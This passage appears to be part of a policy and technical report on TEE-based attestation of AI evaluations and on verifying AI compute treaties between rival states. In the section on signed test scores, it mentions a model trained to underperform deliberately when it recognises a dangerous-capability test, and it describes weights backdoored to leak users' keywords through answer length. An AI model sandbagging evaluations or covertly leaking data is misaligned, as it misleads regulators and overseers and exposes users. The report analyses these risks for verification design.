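| TEE, 4 processor cores | 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores | 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 cores | 4-bit | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No TEE, one L40S GPU | 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the four-core setup without a TEE. At their prices, the TEE setup cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU. The TEE slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, though it also needed a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on a confidential GPU to cost as little as five times the normal price. That estimate now looks pessimistic, because Asad and Grunseid measured performance losses of a few per cent on Blackwell.

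Faster hardware won't remove the other limits. Everyone has to trust the TEE's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. The developer and auditor could make a false score harder to produce by repeating the test on several makers' TEEs. But each extra copy of the weights and questions would give a thief another chance to steal them, as it would with several operators. The design also relies on memory encryption to stop physical attackers, and interposers have since defeated such encryption on Intel and AMD servers.

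The design lets a developer test a compressed model and serve the full one. A signed statement proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the full-precision model scored 7.5 percentage points higher, although it also had a longer context. A regulator should accept a test score only for the version that the developer tested.

### "Model M scored S on test T"

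Suppose a developer gives a regulator a signed statement that model M scored S on test T. To believe the claim, the regulator has to accept all of the following:

| What the regulator has to accept | Does the hardware cover it? |
|---|---|
| A genuine chip signed the statement | Partly: someone may have stolen the key |
| The TEE started the published image | Yes, if the chip's maker built the measurement process correctly |
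| The host did not interfere during the test | Yes, unless the host used a flaw in the TEE |
| The software in the image does what its authors claim | No: someone has to read the source and rebuild the image |
| No unmeasured input changed the result | No: someone has to look for such inputs |
| The TEE loaded the weights and questions whose hashes are in the statement | Indirectly: software calculates the hashes, and the chip signs them |
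| Those weights are the model that the public uses | Only if the public service also runs in TEEs that check the hash |
| Those questions are test T | No: the auditor or regulator has to confirm the hash |
| The scoring rules are fair | No |
| The developer did not choose the best of many runs | No |
| The model had not seen the questions and did its best | No |
| A score of S means that the model is safe enough | No |

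In the prototype, the model running in the TEE scored 51.4 per cent when the team counted unreadable answers as wrong and 57.4 per cent when they left those answers out. A developer could truthfully attest to either number, so the regulator has to know which rule the test program uses.

Repeated runs cause a similar problem. The same 4-bit model scored between 48.6 and 52.6 per cent on the three setups without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in how the model chooses its words. A developer could run the test 20 times and publish only the best result, and the statement would still be genuine. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the random choices in advance, or by requiring the TEE to log the start of every run so that it could tell if a result was missing.

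The hardware also can't detect a model that deliberately does badly. If the test measures a dangerous skill, such as writing malicious software, the developer wants a low score and might train the model to hide the skill when it recognises a test. The TEE would then accurately record a misleading result. Running a test in a TEE gives the regulator less reason to suspect that the developer changed the model, the questions or the score, but it doesn't make the test a better measure of danger.

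### Can the code and weights stay secret?

Keeping the weights secret does little harm to most checks. Nobody can predict a model's behavior by reading its billions of weights, so a regulator with a copy would have to test it anyway. Comparing hashes is enough to confirm that two machines are using the same weights.

This assumes that the weights are only numbers. At the time of the WhatsApp audit, Meta loaded them from pickle files, which can also contain code. Meta planned to show these files only to reviewers who had signed confidentiality agreements, and an insider could have hidden code in them that the reviewers would miss. Meta has since moved to software that doesn't load models from pickle files.

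Weights that contain no code can still help someone spy on users. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to give an unusually long answer whenever a message contains certain words. Someone watching the network couldn't read the encrypted answer but could see its length, and so would know that the user had mentioned one of those words. Published code could prevent this by padding answers to a few standard lengths. Meta has not resolved the finding because it considers the impact low.

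Secret code is a bigger obstacle, because checking a promise to keep no logs requires checking the code. A company can get around this by publishing a small program that runs its secret code in a sandbox with no access to the network or storage. Reviewers then have to check only the small program to confirm that the secret code can't save or send a conversation. Schnabl and colleagues use such a sandbox for private model code. But a sandbox only limits what the code can do, so a secret scoring program that can't leak the weights, for example, could still score answers unfairly.

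To check claims like that, somebody has to read the secret code. A regulator with the legal power to inspect it could do so without revealing it to the company's competitors. Everyone else would have to trust the regulator's reading, and the regulator would have to repeat the review whenever the company changed the code.

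## Whether the chips and their firmware can be audited

A regulator who has read all of a developer's code still has to trust the processor that runs it. Auditing a processor involves four separate questions:

1. **Design:** would a chip built exactly to plan keep the host out?
2. **Firmware:** does the code inside the chip follow the plan?
3. **Silicon:** did the factory make the chip that the engineers designed?
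4. **Keys:** are the chip's secret keys held only where its maker claims?

Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. For example, someone who has copied a chip's key can forge its reports, however well the chip was designed.

### Is the design sound?

Intel and AMD publish detailed specifications for TDX and SEV-SNP. NVIDIA publishes much less about the engines inside its GPUs.

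With a published specification, researchers can attempt formal verification. They write a simplified mathematical model of the system and state a property it should have, for example that no machine can read another's memory. A program then checks whether any possible state of the model violates the property. Unlike ordinary testing, which tries only some cases, a proof covers all of them, but it applies only to the model.

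Witharana, Weerasena and Mishra, in *Formal Verification of Virtualization-based Trusted Execution Environments*, did this for TDX. They proved 15 confidentiality properties and nine integrity properties in about 26 seconds. One property was that if the host looks up a piece of cached data using the wrong machine's key number, it finds nothing. The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- Each CVM has one virtual processor, and its applications run one thread at a time.
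- The code inside the CVM is not malicious.
- The attacker can pause the CVM and run any instruction outside it, but cannot directly alter the CVM's state.

The last assumption excludes much of what real attackers have done, such as switching a victim's CVM into debug mode. The model also describes the TDX module in only 400 lines, whereas version 1.5 alone added nearly 35,000 lines to the real module. It covers creating a CVM, setting its key, handling interrupts and shutting it down, but not live migration, where Google's engineers found their most serious flaw.

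*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, which has a co-author at AMD, applies the same method to SEV-SNP. All 14 confidentiality properties and all seven integrity properties hold in the model. One proof assigns a memory page to machine number 42 and shows that no machine with a different number could own it, as long as the table of page owners is correct. The RMPocalypse and Mior attacks broke SEV-SNP on real AMD processors by corrupting that table.

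Another proved property is that a page's version number can only increase, which should stop an attacker from restoring old data. DDRop still left old data in place on real SEV-SNP servers. The model covers AMD's commands and tables but not the electrical signals that DDRop interferes with. One availability property failed, as expected, because nothing guarantees that a CVM will keep making progress.

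The choice of what to model can reverse the result of a formal verification. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues modelled how TDX sets itself up as well as how it produces attestation reports. When they included the set-up phase, integrity, freshness and secrecy all failed for Intel's claimed list of trusted parts. Earlier work could not have found these failures because it modelled only the attestation protocol. In a talk on this research, Sardar (2024) said that the success of formal methods depends on how close the model is to reality.

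Design proofs are still worth having, because a design flaw affects every chip built to that design. But most of the AMD attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploited details that the proofs' models leave out. Outsiders don't yet have a specification of NVIDIA's GPUs that is complete enough to model.

### Does the firmware follow the design?

To find out whether the firmware can be audited, researchers have to check its code. The TDX module is the best candidate because Intel publishes its source and anyone can rebuild it. In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (2026), Beyer, Chien and colleagues tested six automatic verification tools on the module's unmodified code. The team included an Intel researcher and spent ten to twelve person-months on the work.

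The module has 108 interface functions, through which the host and the CVMs send it requests. Beyer and colleagues chose 22 of them and wrote 418 tasks for the tools. In some tasks, the tools had to check whether a function rejects an invalid request with the right error code. In others, they had to check whether a function changes registers it shouldn't, or whether the program can reach a certain point. The tools had an hour for each task.

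| What the function does | Tasks | Solved by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a CVM | 18 | 17 |
| Sets a CVM's private key | 18 | 16 |
| Produces a measurement report | 10 | 5 |
| Finalises a CVM's launch measurement | 29 | 7 |
| Takes back a page of memory | 25 | 5 |
| All 22 functions | 418 | 245 |

The total is 59 per cent, but this isn't the share of the module proved correct, because the study left out 86 functions and many of the solved tasks showed only that the program can reach a particular point. The study also left out the properties that matter most to a customer, such as whether one CVM's secrets can influence what another CVM sees. Beyer and colleagues call these properties important but say the tools aren't ready for them. Three of the six tools solved none of the tasks, largely because they couldn't handle the way firmware is written.

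The tools also required assumptions about the hardware. When the module's code used a special processor instruction, the researchers usually assumed it could return any value. This is cautious, because a property proved that way holds whatever the instruction returns, but it doesn't test whether the processor carries out the instruction correctly.

Intel has since gone further with researchers at Princeton. *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026) describes proofs about eight sequences of requests, covering 25 functions, for jobs such as starting TDX and setting up or destroying a CVM. The team first proved what each function does on its own, then replaced the function's code with a short summary of the result. The tools verified all eight sequences with these summaries, but every sequence ran past a two-hour limit without them.

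Those proofs do not yet cover several processor cores working at once, as they do in a real server. Huang, who works at Intel, calls the verification of real firmware "a significant research challenge, not a solved problem". There has been progress, though, and property-directed slicing, which removes code irrelevant to the property being checked, could speed it up. In one case, a task that no tool could finish in an hour took seconds after slicing.

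Outsiders can do none of this for firmware that is signed but closed, such as Intel's microcode, most of NVIDIA's GPU firmware, and MCHECK, which runs as part of a microcode update. According to Swidowski and colleagues, MCHECK checks that the protected memory ranges are set up properly and that all cores support the same features. If it wrongly approved a bad configuration, the TDX module would start from false information, and a proof about the module's own code would not reveal the mistake.

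The obstacle to auditing the firmware is mostly commercial. A vendor could let a regulator read the closed source code in private, compile it and compare the result with the firmware that customers receive. As with a developer's secret code, everyone else would have to trust the regulator, and a rival state would have no more reason to trust the regulator than to trust the vendor.

### Did the factory make the chip that was designed?

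AMD and NVIDIA design their chips but pay another company to manufacture them. Someone at the factory could add a hardware trojan, a hidden change to the circuit that weakens the chip or gives an attacker a way in.

In 2013, Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni and colleagues described a hardware trojan designed to go unnoticed when a chip is examined under a microscope and compared with its plan. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. The researchers changed the dopants in existing transistors so that some no longer switched as designed, without adding transistors or moving wires. Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans* quotes their claim that the altered circuit looks legitimate on all the wiring layers. They expected it to pass detailed optical inspection and comparison with a "golden chip",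 one known to be good.

They tried the method on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. A random number generator is a good target because encryption keys depend on it. If a trojan left only 32 unpredictable bits in each 128-bit key, the keys would still look random, but an attacker who knew about the trojan would have to try only about 4.3 billion of them.

In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues stripped a test chip down to the layer just above its transistors and could tell the different dopants apart with an electron microscope, though this took more images than checking the wiring. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is therefore too pessimistic in describing dopant-level trojans as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

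Inspection has also become better at finding ordinary layout changes. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues used four manufactured chips. One team made small changes to the layout files, and another tried to find them by comparing the altered files with microscope images of the unaltered chips. The second team found 37 of 40 changes. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process. The H100 is made with a much newer process with smaller features, and it has far more transistors to photograph.

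An outside auditor faces two further problems. The maker's layout files are secret, and without them an auditor can show only that two chips are alike, not that either matches the design. Inspection at this level also destroys the chip, so the auditor can examine only a sample and has to infer the condition of the rest. If a fraction *f* of the chips contain a trojan and the auditor picks *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one bad chip is

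1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose that 100 of a data centre's 10,000 GPUs have a trojan. If the microscope never misses a trojan, an auditor who destroys 100 randomly chosen GPUs to inspect them has a 63 per cent chance of finding one, and inspecting 300 raises the chance to 95 per cent. But if an attacker needs only ten bad chips, inspecting 300 gives just a 26 per cent chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against tampering with a whole production line but a weak one against a few doctored chips.

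Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) noted in an extended version of *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. An attacker who can use a firmware bug or a $159 interposer hardly needs one. For most customers this is the least urgent of the four gaps, though it would matter more if vendors closed the others. Vendors are also working on the related problem of tampering after manufacture. According to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026), AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon. This should help keep attackers out, but it doesn't make the chip easier to audit.

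### Who holds the keys?

Verifiers accept attestation reports signed with any key that the chip maker has certified. Someone who controlled the maker's certificate authority could therefore forge reports from a nonexistent chip, without breaking into a real one or stealing its key. They could generate a key pair on a laptop, certify the public key as belonging to a genuine processor, and sign any report they liked with the private key.

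*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* calls AMD's approach decentralised because each chip signs its own reports without contacting AMD. That helps if AMD's servers are down or a customer doesn't want AMD to know about each check. Customers still have to trust whoever holds AMD's root key, because the checker accepts any key that the root key certifies.

This is the hardest of the four questions for an auditor to settle. An inspector could visit the vault, watch the staff work and read the logs, which would make abuse harder from then on. But no inspection can prove that nobody copied the key before the inspection, because a key is only a number and copying it leaves the original unchanged.

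Vendors could still limit the damage by publishing every certificate they issue, so that outsiders could check whether there were more certified chips than the factory had made. Checking identifiers against a list of approved machines, like those in TEE Anchor, would expose a chip with an invented identifier. But it would not expose a second key that the certificate authority had certified under the identifier of a real, approved machine. Gloria Z suggests spreading the trust by involving keys from more parties. A forger would then need help from all of them, which is an improvement if they are unlikely to collude.

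### The nuclear precedent

Arms-control researchers have spent decades on a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead, and the country that owns it wants to keep its design secret. An electronic instrument could measure the warhead's radiation and display only "yes" or "no". But the owner fears that an instrument supplied by the inspector would record secrets, and the inspector fears that one supplied by the owner would display "yes" for any object.

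Cankaya reports that after three decades, researchers had failed to build electronics that both sides could trust, beyond extremely minimal chips. Cankaya quotes a review of the field that concluded there was "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

This is strong evidence that it is hard to prove to another party that hardware can be trusted, because the researchers had a clear purpose, could choose every component, and worked with devices far simpler than a GPU. A country can do better when it needs to convince only itself. Cankaya notes that chips with hardened supply chains already protect military air-defence networks, though building such a supply chain takes years and expensive infrastructure. Because a second country would struggle to trust the same chip, Cankaya recommends that researchers give up on shared trusted processors and have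 each side check results on its own hardware.

The warhead-instrument precedent is weaker evidence for cases that require less assurance. A bank choosing a cloud provider, for example, doesn't need proof that no vulnerability exists. Warhead instruments also had almost no commercial market, whereas cloud companies and their customers are already paying for better confidential computing.

### Open chips and built-in fingerprints

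Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem for using TEEs in AI governance but thinks work on it has progressed further than many people realise. Several projects now publish the designs of security chips. OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, and Caliptra is one meant to be built into larger chips, such as processors and GPUs. Tropic Square develops security chips with open designs. Some of these designs have reached commercial products, and Gloria Z gives Chromebooks as an example.

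Open designs narrow the design gap most, because anyone can study the circuit and try to prove things about it. They also narrow the firmware gap if the project publishes the firmware and outsiders can rebuild it. They help a little with silicon by giving inspectors a plan to compare with the finished chip, but Gloria Z concedes that manufacturing is still quite opaque. Open designs don't determine who holds the keys, so a company could build a chip from a fully open design and still certify false identities.

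These projects also cover only a small part of the hardware. An open root of trust could let anyone check how a GPU starts its firmware, but the firmware itself, the memory firewall and the copy engines could all remain closed. The root of trust is still a sensible place to begin because the later checks depend on it. Gloria Z argues that security components shared by parties who distrust each other tend to become public goods, as encryption methods and operating-system kernels did.

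Physically unclonable functions, or PUFs, can remove one opportunity to copy a chip's key. Manufacturing leaves every chip slightly different, and a PUF circuit turns those differences into a number that identifies the chip like a fingerprint. The chip can calculate its key from that number each time it starts, so the factory doesn't have to create a key and store it in the chip.

Even with a PUF, someone still has to state which fingerprint belongs to a genuine chip. If the vendor does this, its certificate authority can still certify a chip that doesn't exist. A regulator could instead record each chip's public key on delivery and accept only those keys. This would avoid relying on the vendor's certificates and reveal whether the operator had later swapped the chip, but it would not reveal a trojan that was already there. Cankaya regards PUFs and tamper-evident seals as helpful but doubts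 that they will give full assurance against a highly capable attacker soon, if ever.

### What the number of bugs can tell an auditor

SEV-SNP was the target of seven attacks in just over a year. Gloria Z argues that a large number of vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily mean the approach is broken. Complex systems always have bugs, and closed designs slow down the people looking for them.

The cause of a flaw matters more than the number of flaws, because the cause determines what can fix it. Intel changed code to fix all five TDX flaws that Google found in 2025. No update can stop interposer attacks on existing servers, though a new chip design could stop them on future ones. The power to certify a false chip would remain even in a product with no bugs.

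Counts become more useful when two teams examine the same version separately. If one team finds *a* flaw*s*, the other finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, a rough estimate of the total is

*a* × *b* / *c*.

Suppose one team finds ten flaws and the other eight, with four in common. The estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they found 14 different flaws, so about six remain. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to miss the subtle ones, so the true number is probably higher. The method doesn't work for the Microsoft and Google reviews of TDX, because Intel had fixed Microsoft's findings before Google began.

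A weak search may find few bugs even in an unsafe product. Swidowski and colleagues ran two automatic code analysers, Frama-C and CodeQL, on the TDX module and got few results, but their review went on to find five vulnerabilities. A worse problem, Huang warns, is that some verification tools misread firmware and give a wrong answer without reporting an error. Intel's researchers have contributed test cases that catch this.

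NVIDIA could use a similar test to make the short list of known GPU flaws more informative. It could plant flaws in a private copy of its firmware, give outside reviewers confidential access to the code and publish how many flaws the reviewers found. If they found nearly all the planted flaws and few real ones, customers would have more reason to trust the firmware than they have now. Customers would still have to trust NVIDIA to plant flaws as subtle as those attackers look for.

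## The argument against relying on this hardware between rival states

Even a processor that passed every audit would have to run in somebody's building, and in an arms-control agreement the building belongs to the party under suspicion. Suppose that two rival states agree not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. One of them, the prover, offers signed attestation reports from its data centres as evidence that it is keeping the agreement. The other, the verifier, has six reasons to hesitate:

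1. The prover owns the building and can touch the machines.
2. It has a state's resources and can practise attacks on identical hardware.
3. The chip makers answer to one side's government, or that government could compel them.
4. The GPU's guarantee rests on the CPU's, so breaking the CPU's protection is enough.
5. Anyone who extracts one chip's key can sign any number of false reports.
6. The reports cover declared work, while another virtual machine or GPU may run undeclared work.

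If these premises hold, the verifier should not accept the reports alone as proof of compliance. The conclusion doesn't depend on all six. A chip maker willing to certify false keys could deceive the verifier without anyone touching a server, and undeclared work would be a problem even if every report were true.

### Guards at the building

TEE.fail and DDRop require an interposer, which a prover can fit in its own data centre whenever it likes. The verifier could respond by helping to guard the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime in which every AI chip sits in a monitored facility. Inspectors have continuing access to the chips, cameras watch them, and sensors measure their power use and network traffic. If the inspectors still can't tell what some of the hardware is doing, the operator has to switch it off, and the inspectors check that it stays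 off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to prevent violations inside the facilities it covers.

States have let a rival's inspectors in before, under nuclear arms control agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the host's representatives accompany these inspectors continuously, which limits spying. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests going further, with neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

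This is a good answer where the prover accepts it, but much of the assurance then comes from the guards and cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out objections about sovereignty. A state might open its commercial data centres but refuse access to its military ones, where the verifier has most to fear. Guards can protect only chips that reach them intact, so somebody also has to watch the chips on their way from the factory.

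### Practice on identical hardware

A state can buy the same servers that the verifier will inspect, ruin as many as it needs while perfecting an attack, and then use that attack once in the monitored building. Today's products offer limited protection against such an opponent. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, current tamper-resistance standards such as FIPS 140-3 were not written with nation states explicitly in mind. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand well-resourced states, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board takes a similar view of confidential computing.

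Ansari thinks that demanding tamper-proof chips sets the wrong standard. His April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and considers three kinds of attacker: companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. For companies and non-state groups, he argues, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A state may well be able to open a chip and edit its circuits, so the aim there should be tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves marks an inspector can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, works in a similar way. Ansari adds that editing thousands of chips one by one is implausible even for a state, and that a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture is the more serious threat.

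Tamper evidence is a more realistic goal, but ordinary servers don't yet provide it. A technician who removed an interposer before an inspection might leave little evidence. Baker and colleagues propose sealed enclosures, with inspectors opening a random sample. Ansari thinks TEEs on AI chips still need research before they are good enough for governance. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years for them to spread widely enough. The UN board reports that expert estimates for hardware that could satisfy rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

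### Chip makers and their governments

The attestation reports described so far all rely on the keys of American companies. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on chip makers based in one country. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in the attestation protocol prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to issue valid reports for a fake TEE. The survey adds that the two could not necessarily decrypt the contents of a genuine TEE already running.

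If the United States is the prover, China has to worry that an American company would certify a false report. If China is the prover and uses American chips, it has to worry that the chips would leak its models.

Rival states could run the same calculation on Chinese and American hardware and require the results to agree. A forger would then need help from both governments, which rivals are unlikely to give. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. The two systems would have to be complete and separate, because in a server with one country's CPU and the other's GPU, either chip maker might be able to corrupt the result alone. Apple's rule that two independent vendors must attest to sensitive components guards against a theft from one company, but it offers less protection against a government with authority over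 both vendors, as the US has over Intel, NVIDIA and Google.

Another safeguard is that employees could expose tampering. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally leaves a paper trail and requires several layers of approval, so many people would know. Certifying one false key would probably involve far fewer people.

### The CPU as the easier target

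The H100's protection depends on a confidential virtual machine (CVM) running on the CPU, so a state can attack whichever of the two is weaker, which so far has usually been the CPU side.

Later hardware could remove this weakness. *AI Security Priorities* suggests an inference-only accelerator that would store the model's weights in a write-once part of its memory. It would sit inside a tamper-resistant module that produces its own attestation reports. Such a chip might not need a CVM to handle the weights in readable form. It would also be of little use for secret training.

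This chip is still a proposal, and states already own millions of ordinary GPUs. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even after a replacement, the verifier would need to know that the prover had not kept some of the old chips.

### How far one stolen key goes

A key extracted through the memory wires, as in TEE.fail, would let the prover sign false reports and, as Scher and Thiergart note, lie about a chip's location. Guarding the building may not keep the key from being stolen, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the seed of an AMD processor's signing key using only software.

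If the verifier registers every machine, as in Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the prover needs a key from every server it wants to lie about. Ansari's point that physical attacks don't scale then applies again.

But the prover may not need many keys. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. To hide what 100 of the GPUs are doing, the prover has to forge reports for only 13 servers. Registration makes it much harder to fake a large share of a data centre, but only slightly harder to fake 1 per cent of it.

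Revocation helps less here than in commerce. A company whose key has leaked has a reason to report the leak, but a prover that has extracted its own key will keep quiet, so the verifier would have to discover the extraction on its own.

### Work that nobody declares

Gloria Z, in a project for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how a prover could cheat while sending only true reports. The hypervisor that starts an approved CVM can start a second one beside it, which runs a different model or skips the monitoring. Because the two are isolated, the approved CVM cannot report on the second. The verifier might receive evidence that every GPU is busy with permitted work while 1 per cent of the computing is used for something else.

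Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. One per cent of that is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations a second,

and reaching the limit of 10²⁴ would take

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. The limit comes from MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which also estimates that 16 H100s need about a week for 10²² operations. As a check, 100 H100s at that rate would need about 16 weeks, or 112 days, for 10²⁴. Both calculations assume the GPUs run close to their maximum speed. Baker and colleagues say training commonly reaches about half the theoretical maximum. At that speed, the secret run would take about 231 days.

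A model of that size would not be exceptional. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the draft treaty estimates that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. But better methods could produce more dangerous models from the same amount of computing.

How much undeclared work a verifier can tolerate depends heavily on the treaty's limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a proposal by Bilge with two limits, one lower than MIRI's and one higher. The table applies all three limits to Gloria Z's data centre, assuming the GPUs run at full speed.

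| Limit in operations | What the proposal does above it | Time to reach it with 1% of the GPUs | Share of the GPUs that would reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (Bilge) | Allows only an international laboratory to train models | 12 days | 0.03% |
| 10²⁴ (MIRI) | Bans training | 116 days | 0.32% |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ (Bilge) | Bans development | 7.9 years | 7.9% |

For a data centre ten times as large, the times and shares would be a tenth of these.

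### How exact the accounting has to be

Workload accounting means showing that all of a facility's computing is declared. The chips could in principle do this themselves. Baker and colleagues outline firmware that signs a certificate for every job and that the operator can't switch off, so no job could run without a certificate. This would expose the second CVM, but the verifier would then depend on the prover's own chips, which would have to withstand attacks by the state that owns them.

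The verifier could instead estimate the total from outside and subtract the declared work. One method is to count the hours for which the GPUs were switched on and work out how many of them the declared jobs needed. To do this, the verifier has to know how efficiently the GPUs ran, and Baker and colleagues say this can vary from below 1 per cent of the theoretical maximum to around 90 per cent. Suppose that the prover says its training ran at 40 per cent when it really ran at 42. It could finish the declared work early and keep a share of

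1 − 40/42 ≈ 4.8 per cent

of the hours for something else. That is 15 times the share that would reach MIRI's limit in a year. To avoid this, the verifier can assume the highest efficiency anyone could achieve, but then an honest prover with slower software will seem to be hiding something.

Power meters provide a second estimate, which has to account for the type of calculation, the cooling, and even the weather. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. A verifier could model and partly correct for this regular variation, but a margin of 0.32 per cent allows little remaining error. Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring chips from outside suits agreements that can tolerate significant error.

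Combining different measurements would make cheating harder because the prover would have to fake all of them consistently. Gloria Z suggests having a GPU run a quick calculation on the weights the prover says are loaded on it, since a GPU that had loaded something else would take too long to return the result. Devices that record network traffic, such as those described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), could provide another check.

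Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. A group of, for example, 128 chips would have fast connections to one another but slow ones to the outside, so it could answer users' questions but not join a large training run. This would work well if the limit on training compute were high, but it isn't enough for MIRI's limit, because 128 GPUs each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second could reach 10²⁴ operations by themselves in about 90 days. The verifier would need smaller groups or another way to monitor what happens inside each one.

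All of this applies only to data centres the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite imagery reliably reveals facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They also cite a count in which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. A hidden room with 100 GPUs would be very hard to find with these methods and would not appear in any attestation report.

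### The cost of being caught

The verifier doesn't have to make cheating impossible if it can make cheating a bad bet. Let *G* be what the prover gains from an undetected violation, *L* what it loses if the verifier catches it, and *p* the chance of being caught. On average, cheating pays only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means that

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, a detection rate above 50 per cent is enough to deter a prover who reasons this way. If the gain is nine times the loss, the rate has to be above 90 per cent. A company caught forging reports might lose its customers and its licence, while a state might think a secret lead in AI is worth almost any sanction. The formula also assumes that a prover who is caught gains nothing, which may be wrong if the prover has already trained the model.

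States could also detect violations without relying on the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, including inspections, energy monitoring and rewards for whistleblowers, and suggests combining them so that one covers the gaps in another. It gives the example of three whistleblowers who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement. The whistleblowers received $83 million.

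A secret training project would also need staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in papers about GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A state could pick a smaller and more loyal team, and automating AI research may reduce the number further. Still, hiding a training project from colleagues, spies and inspectors is likely to be harder than fitting 13 interposers. Deterrence therefore looks more effective against secret training than against forged reports.

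### Four verifiers

The argument is much weaker when the verifier isn't a rival state. The table compares four cases. When the verifier is a cloud customer, the prover is the cloud provider.

| Premise | Cloud customer | Domestic regulator | Insurer | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prover can touch the machines | Yes | Yes, if the developer owns them | Usually | Yes |
| It has a state's resources | No | No | No | Yes |
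| Its government controls the chip makers | Matters mainly to foreign customers | Matters little if the makers are domestic | Rarely matters | Yes, for one side |
| Breaking the CPU's protection is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One key can sign many false reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undeclared work would break the agreement | No | Depends on the rule | No, if the policy names the servers | Yes |

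A cloud customer wants to protect one workload and doesn't care what the provider's other machines are doing. The provider controls the building but would risk its business by stealing from customers. The main remaining danger is therefore an impostor with a stolen key, and a list of approved machines removes much of that danger.

A domestic regulator faces a developer who may own its servers and could afford an interposer. But the regulator can search the premises, question employees under oath, fine the company and order a domestic chip maker to help. It can also compare the developer's claims with cloud companies' billing records, which Ansari rates as usable now. Undeclared work on other models may not matter if the rule is that the public model must be the one that was tested. But if the rule limits the total computing used for training, the regulator has to account for undeclared work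 just as a rival state would, though with far better access.

An insurer that covers AI companies against claims over leaked conversations, and requires them to run approved software in TEEs, can tolerate some false reports. It can refuse to pay a client who cheated, and it can set premiums to cover the fraud it expects to miss. The particular danger for the insurer is a single flaw in TDX, which could expose all its clients in the same week, so their claims would arrive together.

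Ansari similarly rates attestation through TEEs as a strong fit for domestic regulation and voluntary industry schemes, but as "applicable with caveats" for agreements between two states and for wider treaties.

### Confidential computing as one layer

The argument gives rival states a reason not to rely on attestation alone, but no reason to leave it out, because it makes cheating harder. Without attestation, an operator could change the software on a server with a few commands. With it, an operator who wants to cheat has to find an unpatched flaw, steal a key, corrupt a chip maker or hide the work on other hardware. Each of these takes time and involves people who might reveal it.

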